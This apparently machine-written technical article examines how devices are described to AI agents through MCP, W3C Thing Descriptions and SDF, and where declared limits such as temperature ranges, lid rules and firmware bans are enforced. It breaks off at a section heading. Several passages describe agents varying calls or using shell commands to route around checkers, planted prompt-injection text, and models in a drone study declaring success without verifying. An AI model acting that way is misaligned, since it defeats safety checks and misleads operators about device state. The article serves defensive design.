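# Machine-readable device descriptions for AI agents, and whether declared limits hold

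## How a device is described to an AI agent, and where a limit can act

A device description is a machine-readable document that lists what a device can measure and do, with which parameters and under which limits. A thermostat's description might include the temperature reading, the set-point a program may change, the values allowed for that set-point, and an alarm. Engineers call each interaction an affordance, which can be a property to read or set, an action to invoke, or an event to receive. Programmers were the first to use these documents. AI agents, programs in which a large language model chooses each step, now also take them as input to operate laboratory instruments, drones and household appliances.

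A human developer reads an interface's documentation once and then writes code, whereas an agent works from the description each time it plans a step, as Gaikwad observes in *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working paper with no standing as a standard). A developer who reads "4 to 95 °C" can write code that applies the range the same way on every run. An agent interprets the text again at every step, with no guarantee of the same outcome.

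A declared limit is any restriction in a device's description, whether or not anything enforces it. Whether the limit holds depends on how often the agent attempts something the limit rules out and how often the device carries out those attempts.

### The tool-calling loop

A language model produces text and nothing else. To let it operate equipment, developers wrap it in a loop of ordinary software.

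The loop starts when the surrounding program puts tool definitions into the model's context, which is the text the model receives before it generates anything. Each definition gives the name of an operation the model may call, an explanatory text and a description of the parameters. The user's request, such as "hold these samples at 60 degrees for ten minutes", goes into the same context. The model then generates either an answer for the user or a call, which consists of a tool's name and argument values in an agreed format. Software parses the call and forwards it to the program that controls the device. That program performs the operation, fails, or rejects the call. It sends back a result, which the surrounding software adds to the context as text. The model then generates again, and the loop repeats until it produces an answer instead of another call.

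The model receives only text about the device, some of which may be several minutes old. At least one piece of conventional software sits between a call the model generates and a moving part, and that software can block the call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises the messages in this loop between a client on the model's side and a server that offers the tools. For a laboratory instrument, the server would typically be a small program next to the driver, the software that translates between a computer and one hardware device. According to the specification's *Tools* page (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the tool definitions. When the model selects a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and the server replies with content, usually text, and a flag that marks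 errors.

The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the maintainers' roadmap, from Model Context Protocol (2026), lists the next release for 30 March 2027. The protocol is widely used. Announcing the July version, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software kits, and by late November Anthropic's figure was above 700 million, as ITmedia reported in *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？*. Downloads are a poor measure of deployments because automated builds download the same package repeatedly, and most servers that use the protocol have nothing to do with hardware. The format matters here because a device is now more likely to be described to a model in this format than in any other.

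### A heating block in MCP's terms

An MCP tool definition has a `name`, a `description` in prose, and an `inputSchema` for the parameters. It can also include a `title` for display, icons, an `outputSchema` for the results, and `annotations` about the tool's behaviour. Both schemas use JSON Schema, a standard language for stating the fields, types, ranges and permitted values of structured data.

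Take a laboratory heating block, invented for the purpose, with three rules. Its target temperature must lie between 4 and 95 °C. It must not heat above 40 °C while the lid is open. And no agent may update its firmware, the software inside the device. These are examples of the three kinds of declared limit that recur throughout the subject: a range limit on one parameter, a state-dependent rule that applies only in some conditions, and a prohibition that rules an action out altogether. A plausible first attempt at the definition would look like this:

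```json
{
  "name": "set_block_temperature",
  "description": "Sets the heating block's target temperature. Do not heat above 40 °C while the lid is open. Agents must not update the firmware.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "target_celsius": {
        "type": "number",
        "minimum": 4,
        "maximum": 95
      }
    },
    "required": ["target_celsius"],
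    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The range limit is the only one with its own schema keywords. `minimum` and `maximum` express it exactly, so any standard validator (a program that checks data against a schema and returns valid or invalid) will reject a target of 120 without needing any information about heating blocks. The neighbouring lines help enforce it. `type` rejects the string "120", which `maximum` alone would accept because it applies only to numbers. `required` rejects a call with no temperature. `additionalProperties: false` rejects arguments the schema doesn't define, such as an `override` flag made up by the model; a schema without that line accepts them.

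Even JSON Schema has no units for its numbers, so "Celsius" appears only in the parameter's name. If a model follows a protocol written in Fahrenheit and sends 60, the call is valid, and the block will heat the samples to 60 °C instead of about 16 °C.

The lid rule is harder, and the July 2026 version of MCP has made it more confusing, in a way, by making it possible to write something that looks like a solution. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that input schemas may now use any keyword of the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema. That includes conditionals, as Model Context Protocol (2026) had explained in its notes on the release candidate. A developer could therefore add a required argument `lid`, with the permitted values "open" and "closed", and write:

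```json
"if": {
  "properties": { "lid": { "const": "open" } }
},
"then": {
  "properties": { "target_celsius": { "maximum": 40 } }
}
```

The conditional's logic is correct, but a validator can only detect contradictions between the call's arguments. It has no access to the lid, so it can't check whether the arguments are true. If the lid is open but the model's context holds an outdated "closed" reading, the model writes "closed", the schema accepts 80 °C, and the block heats with its lid open.

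Another way is to keep the schema simple and change it as the device changes, so that the server lists the tool with a maximum of 40 while the lid is open. MCP lets a server's list of tools change over time and has a notification for such changes. But under the specification, the list must not vary as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. That seems to allow the change when a technician lifts the lid by hand, but apparently not when the agent opened it with an earlier call. Servers also set how long clients may reuse a list, five minutes in the specification's example, so a client could still be using the old maximum after the lid opens.

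In practice, a rule like this usually becomes a sentence in the `description`, with or without a matching check in the server's code. Gaikwad likewise advises that when an operation works only in certain states, the description should document those states and the transitions between them.

The firmware rule has no natural place in the input schema, because the schema constrains the arguments of one tool and the rule concerns an operation that this tool does not perform. The definition above puts the rule in prose. The better option is to offer the agent no `update_firmware` tool. MCP allows a server to vary its tool list with the caller's credentials, so the server could list the firmware tool for a technician's client and omit it for the agent's.

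Leaving out a tool is a strong limit, but it has two weaknesses. First, the tool list doesn't show whether an operation was ruled out or just never added, so an agent that needs newer firmware to finish its task has no reason to stop looking for another way to install it. Second, the missing MCP tool doesn't prevent the update if the agent can run commands on the laboratory computer and the manufacturer's update program is installed there. In a March 2026 post, Model Context Protocol (2026) makes the more general point that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session and no single server can describe it.

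### Annotations, and why a client must distrust them

The last block of the definition looks like the place for safety information. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, gives the exact meanings of the fields and the values a client should assume when a server omits them.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if absent | Heating block |
|---|---|---|---|
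| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may be destructive, where "false" means purely additive | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no additional effect | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open set of outside entities, as a web search does | true | false |

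The heating block's tool is idempotent, because setting the target to 60 °C twice has the same effect as setting it once. Whether it is destructive is a matter of judgement. The distinction between destructive and additive changes suits files and records, but changing a temperature set-point is neither. Marking the tool as destructive is the careful choice, because the wrong temperature can ruin a sample.

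All four annotations are hints, because the server's developer writes them about the developer's own tool and nothing in the protocol compares them with what the tool does. A server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes files. The specification therefore says clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to the reference page, clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

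The designers argued over whether a field like this was worth having. During review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of MCP, wondered how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer thought clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

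Untrusted hints can still be useful, because a false hint does more harm in one direction than in the other. A client that sees `readOnlyHint: true` may skip the dialog in which a user confirms the call, so a false "true" removes a safeguard. A false `destructiveHint: true` only adds an unnecessary dialog. For the same reason, the defaults treat a tool without annotations as one that modifies things, perhaps destructively, and interacts with the outside world. A client can safely let untrusted hints make it more careful, but it needs a reason to trust them before letting them make it less careful.

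A laboratory that runs its own server has such a reason, and its hints may all be accurate. But four true-or-false values cannot express any of the three rules, on 95 °C, the lid and the firmware. In their March post, the maintainers say that a proposal whose value depends on the annotation being true is really a request for a contract, and that contracts belong in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime. Many servers omit even the existing hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients that use the hints mostly do so to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. As of the March post, no client let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in approval prompts. The closest thing in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had switched on. The Model Context Protocol project has since set up an interest group to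 assess whether the four hints are adequate, and the group has six proposals for changes to consider.

### Where a limit can act

A declared limit can take effect at four places along the loop.

The earliest point at which a limit can act is when the model processes the text. Every limit can act here, including the lid rule and the firmware ban, because prose can express any of them, but none is guaranteed to. Gaikwad writes that models follow sentences such as "call this carefully" unevenly, and recommends replacing them with fields and flags wherever possible. This is a practitioner's judgement, plausible but not backed by measurements. The model also receives tool descriptions, results and documents through the same channel as its instructions, so a malicious sentence planted in any of these can compete with the sentence about the lid. For this reason, Gaikwad wants access decisions enforced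 at the interface and not in the agent's prompt.

A limit can next act while the model generates the call. A model produces its output in small units of text called tokens. With constrained decoding, the software running the model blocks every token that would make the output violate a given schema or grammar. If the system supports numeric bounds, the model cannot output an out-of-range target such as 120. Constrained decoding enforces only what the schema expresses, and the schema does not account for the lid.

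Once the agent has made a call, a checker can test it. A checker is ordinary software that compares each call with the declared limits before the call reaches the device. The server is the obvious place for one, because the MCP specification requires servers to validate all tool inputs. The client's duties are mostly recommendations, such as showing users the inputs and asking them to confirm sensitive operations. Unlike the schema, a checker in the server can query the lid sensor at the moment of the call. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) explains that MCP is a stateless protocol, meaning that a server must not infer anything from earlier requests. This does not hinder a rule about the lid, because the sensor's value comes from the device rather than from the conversation.

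Organisations can also check calls at a network gateway between client and server. Since July, requests over HTTP carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse every call to `update_firmware` without reading the message body. A server can also have selected arguments copied into headers, but only strings, integers and booleans. The heating block's temperature can't be copied because the schema types it as a `number`. To make it readable at the gateway this way, a developer would have to change the type to integer and accept whole degrees.

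When a value is out of range, the MCP server returns an error in the ordinary result, with text the model can use to correct its next attempt, such as "target must be between 4 and 95". Clients should pass this error on to the model. A call to a tool that does not exist produces a different kind of error, which clients may pass on but do not have to, because the model is less likely to recover from it.

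A person can act as a check at the same point. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and the current version lets a server pause a call, ask the user for something, and continue once the client sends the answer. A server for the heating block could ask "Is the lid closed?" before heating above 40 °C. According to ITmedia, Anthropic made this feature generally available in its Claude products on 24 November 2026, with spending and data deletion as the typical uses. The answer comes back through the client, so the server relies on the client to have actually asked someone.

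The last place a limit can act is the device itself, including its driver. A thermostat that cuts out at 95 °C does so whichever program sent the command, even if the command bypassed MCP. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, a set of conventions for device drivers, enforces its limits at this level. The device can also enforce the lid rule after a command has passed every check, which nothing upstream can do. Suppose the agent sets 80 °C with the lid closed, and ten minutes later a technician opens the lid. The rule is now broken, but there is no call to block, so only something that watches the lid continuously can respond. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Huawei system for supervising device agents, treats it as a basic feature of physical work that a condition software has verified may stop being true before the action that depends on it begins.

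### Declared, attempted, executed

An attempt is a call the model issues, whether or not the device carries it out. An executed violation is an attempt that breaks a declared limit and that the device carries out. The distinction matters when comparing published failure rates. A test against a simulated device with no checker measures attempts, while an incident log from a working laboratory records executions, and the two rates can differ by orders of magnitude for the same model.

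Let *a*, the attempt rate, be the share of calls that break a declared limit. Let *b* be the share of those violating attempts that get through everything between the model and the device. Executed violations per call are then *a* × *b*. If calls are independent of one another, the probability of at least one executed violation in *n* calls is

$$1 - (1 - ab)^n.$$

Suppose 3% of a model's calls violate a limit and no checker is in place, so *b* = 1. Over 100 calls, perhaps a day or two of routine work for an instrument, the probability of at least one executed violation is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a checker is added that lets through 1% of violating calls, the rate of executed violations falls to 0.03% per call and the probability over 100 calls falls to about 3%, even though the model attempts violations just as often.

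Because the factors are multiplied, a developer could reach the same 3% without a checker by improving the model until *a* fell to 0.03%. That improvement would be hard to verify. A tester who sees no violations needs about 10,000 calls to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.03%, and the result holds only for calls like those in the test. The test also needs repeating whenever the model changes. A checker for the range limit is a few lines of code that someone can test at 3.9, 4, 95 and 95.1. This difference in testing is the main reason to enforce limits in software wherever software can express them, even when the model rarely breaks them.

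All of these figures, including the 3% and the 1%, are illustrative. The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation, because real errors often cluster. If the context contains a wrong lid status in 3% of sessions, all 100 calls in those sessions break the lid rule, and the other sessions are clean, then the attempt rate is still 3% and the average session still has three violations. But with no checker, the probability that a given session has any violations is 3% rather than 95%, and each affected session has 100.

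The model's errors can also coincide with the gaps in the checker, which is the more worrying case. A checker usually stops all the violations its developer wrote a test for and misses the others, so *b* depends on which limits the model breaks. Suppose that out of every 100 calls, two break the temperature range and one breaks the lid rule, and that the checker tests only for the range. It would look flawless in a test of range violations. Yet *b* is one third, the rate of executed violations is 1% per call, and the probability of at least one in 100 calls is about 63%. Something like this seems likely to be common, since a rule that depends on the state of the device is both awkward to write into a checker and easy for a model to break. Checking the lid rule and following it both require knowing whether the lid is open.

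Retries can raise or lower the numbers. An agent that receives a clear error may stay within the limit for the rest of the session, which lowers *a*. An agent that still has to finish its task may instead vary the call until a version gets through. Repeating an identical call won't get past a fixed rule, but using a different tool, or a shell command that reaches the same heater, is a new attempt that the checker may have no rule for.

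## The W3C Thing Description, tested on drones

The Thing Description, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes a whole device, whereas an MCP tool definition describes a single operation. It lists the readings the device offers, the actions it can perform, the notifications it can send, and a network address for each of them. W3C published the first version in 2020, well before language models were calling tools, and designed it for conventional programs. The current version, *Web of Things (WoT) Thing Description 1.1* (2023), is a Recommendation, which is W3C's name for a finished standard. W3C compares a Thing Description to the index.html page of a website, because a program can find everything else from there.

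### The heating block as a Thing Description

The format sorts affordances into properties, actions and events. A program can read a property, set it, or watch it for changes. An action typically starts a physical process that takes time.

Here is the heating block from the previous section in this format. The listing leaves out the device's base address and the `@context` line, which gives the vocabulary version and defines `om` as the prefix for a published list of units.

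```json
{
  "title": "HeatingBlock",
  "securityDefinitions": {
    "login": { "scheme": "basic", "in": "header" }
  },
  "security": "login",
  "properties": {
    "blockTemperature": {
      "type": "number",
      "unit": "om:degreeCelsius",
      "readOnly": true,
      "forms": [{ "href": "temperature" }]
    },
    "lid": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["open", "closed"],
      "readOnly": true,
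      "forms": [{ "href": "lid" }]
    }
  },
  "actions": {
    "setTarget": {
      "description": "Sets the target temperature. Do not heat above 40 °C while the lid is open.",
      "input": {
        "type": "number",
        "unit": "om:degreeCelsius",
        "minimum": 4,
        "maximum": 95
      },
      "safe": false,
      "idempotent": true,
      "forms": [{ "href": "target" }]
    }
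  },
  "events": {
    "overheated": {
      "data": { "type": "number", "unit": "om:degreeCelsius" },
      "forms": [{ "href": "alarm", "subprotocol": "longpoll" }]
    }
  }
}
```

The part under `input` is a data schema. Most of its terms come from JSON Schema, so `minimum` and `maximum` work as they did in the MCP definition. `enum` restricts the lid to two values, and `multipleOf` could restrict the target to half-degree steps. W3C adds `unit`, which JSON Schema lacks. A validator still checks only the number, but a program or model that reads the unit can use it to convert a Fahrenheit value.

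W3C defines `readOnly` as a hint. By default, the description offers an operation for reading a read-only property but none for writing it. Actions have two similar flags, `idempotent` and `safe`, which are both false unless the author sets them. `idempotent` means much the same as MCP's hint of that name. `safe` means that invoking the action changes no internal state, so a program could reuse an earlier response. The flag doesn't cover injury or damage, so a manufacturer could mark a laser rangefinder's `measure` action as safe even if the beam can hurt someone's eyes.

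The `forms` connect each affordance to a network protocol, a mapping W3C calls a protocol binding. A form gives an address and, where the defaults don't fit, the operation and the data format. Over HTTP the defaults are GET for reading a property, PUT for writing one and POST for invoking an action. An affordance can have several forms, such as one for HTTP and another for CoAP (a lighter protocol for small devices), and a program uses one it supports.

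Every Thing Description must also name at least one security scheme, even if it is `nosec`, meaning no security. The scheme in the listing requires a username and password, but the description must never contain the password itself. According to W3C, the description is meant to tell a program that already has authorisation how to connect, and can't grant authorisation.

### What the vocabulary lacks, and who checks

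As before, the range limit is in the schema and the lid rule is in prose. Unlike the MCP definition, the description lists the lid as a property, so a program can find out that the lid has a state and where to read it. But W3C's vocabulary has no term for a precondition, and nothing in the document links `lid` to `setTarget`.

W3C's subset of JSON Schema leaves out the conditional keywords, but the standard allows extra terms through an extension mechanism, so a laboratory could define its own term for "requires lid closed". Programs written for that laboratory would apply the term, but others would ignore it because they can't interpret it.

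There is no term for a prohibition either. The author can leave the firmware update out of the description or put it behind a credential. With OAuth, a common system of access tokens, each form can require its own scope, meaning a named permission. One of W3C's examples requires a "limited" scope for reading a device's status and a "special" one for configuring it. A firmware form could similarly require a scope that only technicians hold. This would keep an agent out as long as nobody gave it a technician's token, but the description would show only the required permission, not the rule that no agent may update the firmware.

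W3C makes the Consumer, its name for the program that uses the device, responsible for validating inputs. In general, Consumers should follow the data schemas strictly and send nothing that the description does not provide for. The schemas should accurately represent what the device accepts, and W3C notes that many descriptions will document interfaces that already exist. A maximum of 95 is therefore closer to a description of the heating block than to a limit imposed on it. If the block accepts 120, the description is inaccurate under the standard.

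W3C distinguishes three levels of validation for a Thing Description. The lowest, minimal validation, checks only the description, so a description can pass and still state a limit that the hardware doesn't have. Only full validation compares the description with the device's behaviour, and W3C considers it appropriate during development, before release and possibly after installation.

A Consumer should follow the schemas strictly, but when the Consumer is an agent, part of it is a language model. The software between the model and the device then has to check that the schemas are followed, and how much it can check depends on how it presents the description to the model.

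### From affordances to tools

In the simplest arrangement, the agent's own software would read Thing Descriptions. W3C's *Agent Integrations Are Documents*, an announcement of a community-group talk, describes thingctx, a personal project by the Microsoft engineer Sherif Abdelwahab. Thingctx maps affordances directly to tool calls, so nobody has to write and run a separate server for each device. For now, it is more common to use a bridge that reads the descriptions and offers the devices over MCP.

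WoT-MCP, an open-source bridge of this kind, has two strategies. According to Glama's *wot-mcp* page, the "explicit" strategy creates one tool to read each property, a second if the property is writable, and one for each action, with the input schema taken directly from the Thing Description. The heating block becomes three tools. The `setTarget` tool keeps the limits of 4 and 95 as schema keywords, which both constrained decoding and an ordinary validator can use.

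The "generic" strategy uses the same four tools for any number of devices: `list_devices`, `read_property`, `write_property` and `invoke_action`. `invoke_action` takes a device's identifier, an action name and optional parameters. A laboratory with twenty heating blocks would need 60 tools under the first strategy but only four under the generic one, which is why the project recommends the generic strategy for large installations.

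The saving makes range limits harder to enforce. `invoke_action` has to serve a heating block, a centrifuge and a lamp, so its schema can't include a maximum of 95 for one action on one device. The model can get the range only from the result of `list_devices`, where it is mixed with other text and may appear many steps before the call. Constrained decoding against the tool's schema will still produce a well-formed call, but the temperature in it may be 120 °C. The server can meet MCP's requirement to validate tool inputs by checking only that `action_name` is a string.

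A single `invoke_action` tool also has only one `destructiveHint` annotation for all actions, so a client that asks for confirmation before destructive calls must either ask before every action, even switching on a lamp, or never ask.

The bridge has the Thing Description, so it can look up the schema for the requested action and validate the parameters against it before forwarding the call. That would make the range limit a hard check again under either strategy. But someone has to write the lookup, whereas any standard validator can check the parameters when each action has its own tool. WoT-MCP's first release also lacks authentication and other security mechanisms, so the scopes in a Thing Description offer little protection for devices behind the bridge.

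Large tool sets do cause problems for models. oneM2M, a partnership of standards bodies that maintains a common platform for connected devices, advises developers to keep the number of tools small when they connect that platform to agents through MCP. Every tool's description takes up context, and models become less accurate, especially smaller ones. In enterprise software, tool definitions alone can take up well over 100,000 tokens. For systems that need many tools (more than 20, for example), oneM2M recommends that a deterministic part of the agent make the tool calls, because language models are unreliable at choosing among so many.

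It also recommends loading tools in layers. The agent first receives only an overview of what the platform can do, then retrieves the details for the task it has chosen, and then makes the calls. The range limits stay in the schema if the second step produces a proper tool definition, but they are again only text if it produces a passage of documentation.

Lemée tried something close to the first option at the University of St. Gallen. The system, described in *Integrating Agentic Web Standards in Multi-Agent Systems Using Hypermedia*, turns each affordance into its own MCP tool but shows the agent only the tools that a second language model judges relevant to the agent's current goal. With a Thing Description as the source, an agent using this interface moved a simulated robot arm by 10 centimetres in all 15 runs. But when GPT-4.1 mini selected the tools, only one in five of those shown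 for the robot task was relevant, and one smaller model used as the selector hid the robot's controls altogether.

Such a filter helps with context but is a poor way to withhold a dangerous action. Lemée prompts the selecting model to treat hiding a useful tool as worse than showing a useless one, which makes sense for completing tasks, but a prohibition needs the opposite priority. The method also drops any affordance without a prose description, so a harmless action can be lost because its author didn't describe it. Tools are also delivered as a side effect of an earlier call, which MCP's current rules on tool lists apparently forbid.

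### Ten simulated drones

The most detailed test of Thing Descriptions with language models comes from the University of Bologna. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mission in ordinary language and let them fly a swarm of ten simulated drones from take-off to landing without human help. The simulation ran on ArduPilot, widely used autopilot software that reproduces flight physics and detects collisions.

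Each drone had its own Thing Description, which listed actions such as taking off, flying to a position and landing, and properties such as position, flight mode and battery level. A small program for each drone, called a Servient, translated these into autopilot commands. An MCP gateway connected the agent to the drones using the generic strategy, with one tool each for finding devices, reading a property, writing a property and calling an action.

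The gateway validated each call against the schema of the generic tool. The Servient then validated the action's inputs and the drone's state. For example, it would refuse a take-off with an altitude of zero or less. A drone must be in "guided" mode before it can take off on command, so the Servient switched it to that mode automatically. The lid rule is harder to satisfy automatically, since a heating block usually can't close its own lid.

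The agent's prompt contained the mission rules, including fixed core instructions to verify the drones' state, avoid collisions and finish safely. The software could also inject short "guardrail" prompts when it detected problems, such as the model declaring success without checking, repeating calls that achieved nothing, or trying to stop while a drone was still airborne or armed (with its motors enabled). The researchers wrote these prompts after watching early runs fail. The paper calls them runtime guardrails, but they are text reminders that the model can disregard.

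Six models flew four missions, ten times each, for 240 runs in all:

- In the first mission, the swarm covered a rectangle of 400 by 300 metres with its cameras. A planning tool divided the area into cells and gave each drone a position and an altitude.
- The second was the same task without the planning tool, so the model had to work out positions from the area's geometry and the cameras' field of view.
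- In the third, the drones formed a star with 5 metres between them. The researchers deliberately sent drones to distant places in the formation so that their paths were likely to cross.
- In the fourth, drones flew within range of four ground sensors to collect readings, and the agent then had to start irrigation only if the mean humidity was below 57% or the temperature above 30 °C.

The planner's calculation shows what a model had to do without it. A drone at altitude *a*, with a camera whose field of view is *θ*, sees a circle of radius *a* tan(*θ*/2). To cover a rectangular cell from its centre, the circle must reach the corners, so the planner sets

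$$a = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{w^2 + h^2}}{\tan(\theta/2)},$$

where *w* and *h* are the sides of the cell. A cell of 80 by 150 metres and a 90-degree camera would need 85 metres. The planner then cuts the result off at the mission's minimum and maximum altitudes, which makes it one of the few places in the system where software applied a mission limit on the model's behalf.

The table gives the percentage of successful runs. Claude's coverage figures follow from the paper's text. For Qwen's first result, the paper says only that the model was marginally capable.

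| Model | Coverage, with planner | Coverage, no planner | Star formation | Irrigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| GLM 4.7 | 100 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | marginal | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The two coverage columns aren't directly comparable because they use different tests for success. With the planner, every drone had to reach its assigned place, land and disarm. Without it, a run passed if a single drone took off and later landed inside the rectangle. Both tests required zero collisions. Iannoli and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 interacted badly with the planner, but its rise from 20% to 100% without the planner could just as well reflect the easier test. There is stronger evidence that planning tools help, because GLM, Grok and Claude all did worse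 without the planner even though the test was much easier.

Small differences between the models' success rates mean little. With ten runs each, GPT's 60% and GLM's 50% on the star formation differ by one run, and even ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 70%. Some models received extra tools that bundled common sequences of calls, so the models were not tested under quite the same conditions. All six models date from 2025, so the success rates are probably out of date, but the ways the runs failed are likely to stay informative for longer.

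### Valid calls, failed missions

Nearly all the failures the paper describes were poor or unfinished plans made up of valid calls. In the coverage mission, GPT-5.2 often reached the planned positions but then failed to land and disarm the swarm. Grok completed the same task in 70% of runs, or in every run if the landing requirement is ignored. No checker that examines calls can stop this kind of failure, because the model never made the necessary call. A landing timer on the drone, or software that lands every drone when the agent stops, could deal with it.

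The collisions in the star formation are a different problem. GPT had three collisions across its ten runs and GLM had two, while Qwen had many more than any other model. Grok and Claude rarely had collisions and failed for other reasons, such as not finishing the mission. The core prompt explicitly prioritized avoiding collisions, so the simulator was carrying out commands that broke a stated rule. Yet each command to fly to a position could be valid for the drone that received it. A Thing Description covers one drone, so the distance between two drones is not one of its parameters. A checker would need the positions and planned paths of the whole swarm.

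The irrigation mission has the closest thing to a state-dependent rule, although the rule came from the mission rather than a device's description. GPT and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in 90% of their runs but made the right decision in only 40%. Since the correct answer was "irrigate" about half the time, random guessing would have done at least as well. GPT tended to irrigate when it shouldn't have, and DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have. GLM decided correctly every time. The rule needs only two averages and two comparisons, and a checker with access to the sensors could have blocked every one of GPT's unwarranted irrigations. However, the Thing Description's vocabulary cannot express the rule.

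The study does not count the calls that the gateway or the Servients rejected, so we can't tell how often the models attempted something that a drone's description ruled out. It also doesn't show what the guardrail prompts achieved. In the abstract, the researchers credit both planning tools and runtime guardrails with substantially improving robustness, but they removed only the planning tool. If the guardrails were active throughout, as seems to be the case, GPT left landings unfinished despite a reminder written for exactly that situation.

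Models found the drones, read their state and flew them through four generic tools, so the results don't count against Thing Descriptions as interfaces. But the results do suggest that a Thing Description can't express the limits that mattered most in these missions, which depended instead on prompts and on code in the Servients. That approach leaves safety to runtime code, which is also the criticism behind the rival Device Context Protocol.

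### The Semantic Definition Format and a draft for agents

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has its own format for describing devices. *Semantic Definition Format (SDF) for Data and Interactions of Things*, by Koster, Bormann and Keränen, uses the same division into properties, actions and events, and takes similar range keywords from JSON Schema. An SDF model describes a kind of device, such as "switch", and contains no addresses. A separate document maps it to a protocol. The format became a Proposed Standard, the first level of the IETF's standards track, in January 2026. The companion document on protocol mapping was in its working group's final review at the end of June, according to the IETF's page *A Semantic Definition Format for Data and Interactions of Things (asdf)*.

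SDF offers less than the Thing Description for restrictions. Its data definitions for properties are not meant to constrain messages on the network; the protocol mapping is meant to do that. Koster and colleagues also acknowledge that SDF cannot model the physical effects that actions often have. An SDF model of a heating block can define `setTarget` as taking a number from 4 to 95, but it cannot represent the block getting hot.

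*Agentic AI Operation of Constrained RESTful Environments* (Jimenez, 2026) describes how an agent could run a home from SDF models. Software collects the models at the start and condenses them into the prompt, one line per resource, so that `thermostat Cel 0..35` appears under the name of each room. In testing, this cut invalid tool calls from roughly one in three to fewer than one in twenty. The drone study reports no comparable figure. Jimenez's figure is informal, and "invalid" may well include wrong device names as well as out-of-range values, but it is some evidence that limits given as text influence a language model.

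Jimenez's draft supplements the text with a generic `set_resource` tool, which the agent uses to change devices. The tool reads each value back after writing it, so the model can check whether the thermostat actually went to 22. The draft also sorts devices by what the agent may do with them. The agent can adjust lights, blinds and thermostats by itself within safe bounds, but it needs a person's confirmation every time for locks and alarms. It never sees devices irrelevant to the request. These categories supply part of what the description formats lack, but SDF has no dedicated field for them, and they come from the device's model and local policy together. Safety bounds should hold regardless of the agent's reasoning, so a thermostat should itself reject a dangerously low setting.

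All this is a proposal by one engineer at Ericsson. The datatracker, the IETF's register of documents, lists Jiménez's text of 3 July 2026 as an individual draft that no IETF group has adopted, and it expires on 4 January 2027 unless someone renews it. In related slides, *Extending SDF and CoAP for AI Agent Interaction with IoT Devices*, Corneo, Jiménez and Keränen report two problems from their own projects. AI models hallucinate when fields in an SDF model are missing or badly written, so the quality of the description affects the calls they make. And a device using CoAP cannot tell whether a request comes from an AI agent, a person or another machine. Unless the agent has its own credentials, a heating block on CoAP could not enforce the rule that no agent may update its firmware, even if its description could state it.

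## Strict tool calling: blocking invalid output as it is generated

The Thing Description, SDF and MCP all let an author state a range limit in schema keywords such as `minimum` and `maximum`. Software can enforce those keywords while the model is writing the call, using constrained decoding. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this technique for tool calls as "strict" mode. It removes invalid continuations so that the model writes something else, whereas a checker would reject the call.

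### From schema to mask

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and the software running it picks one. Constrained decoding acts after the model assigns the probabilities and before the software picks a token.

Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar or, for simple schemas, a finite automaton (a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive). It then runs a loop, which Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, give as the general algorithm:

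1. The software reads the output so far and updates the state of the grammar.
2. From that state it computes the set *A* of allowed tokens, meaning those after which a valid output is still possible.
3. The model computes its probabilities *p* as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every token outside *A* to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one.
5. It picks a token from the new distribution, adds it to the output and starts again, unless the token marks the end.

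Step 4 is the mask. As a formula, the new probability of a token *t* is

$$p'(t) = \begin{cases} p(t)/Z & \text{if } t \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } Z = \sum_{s \in A} p(s).$$

*Z* is the total probability the model assigned to allowed tokens before masking. If it is close to 1, the model would almost always have produced an allowed token anyway, so the mask changes almost nothing.

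Step 2 is the hard part to engineer, because a model's tokens do not match the symbols of a grammar. One token may contain a quotation mark, a colon and a space, or the last digit of a number and a bracket. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that this mismatch can noticeably reduce accuracy. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a method that analyses the vocabulary and the grammar's symbols together in advance, so that the software can find valid tokens quickly during generation.

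The method needs no retraining, but it needs the model's full probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) pointed out that commercial services did not give customers that access. A laboratory can therefore choose its own decoding engine if it runs an open model, but with a hosted model it has to use whatever the provider has built.

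### How 120 becomes 12

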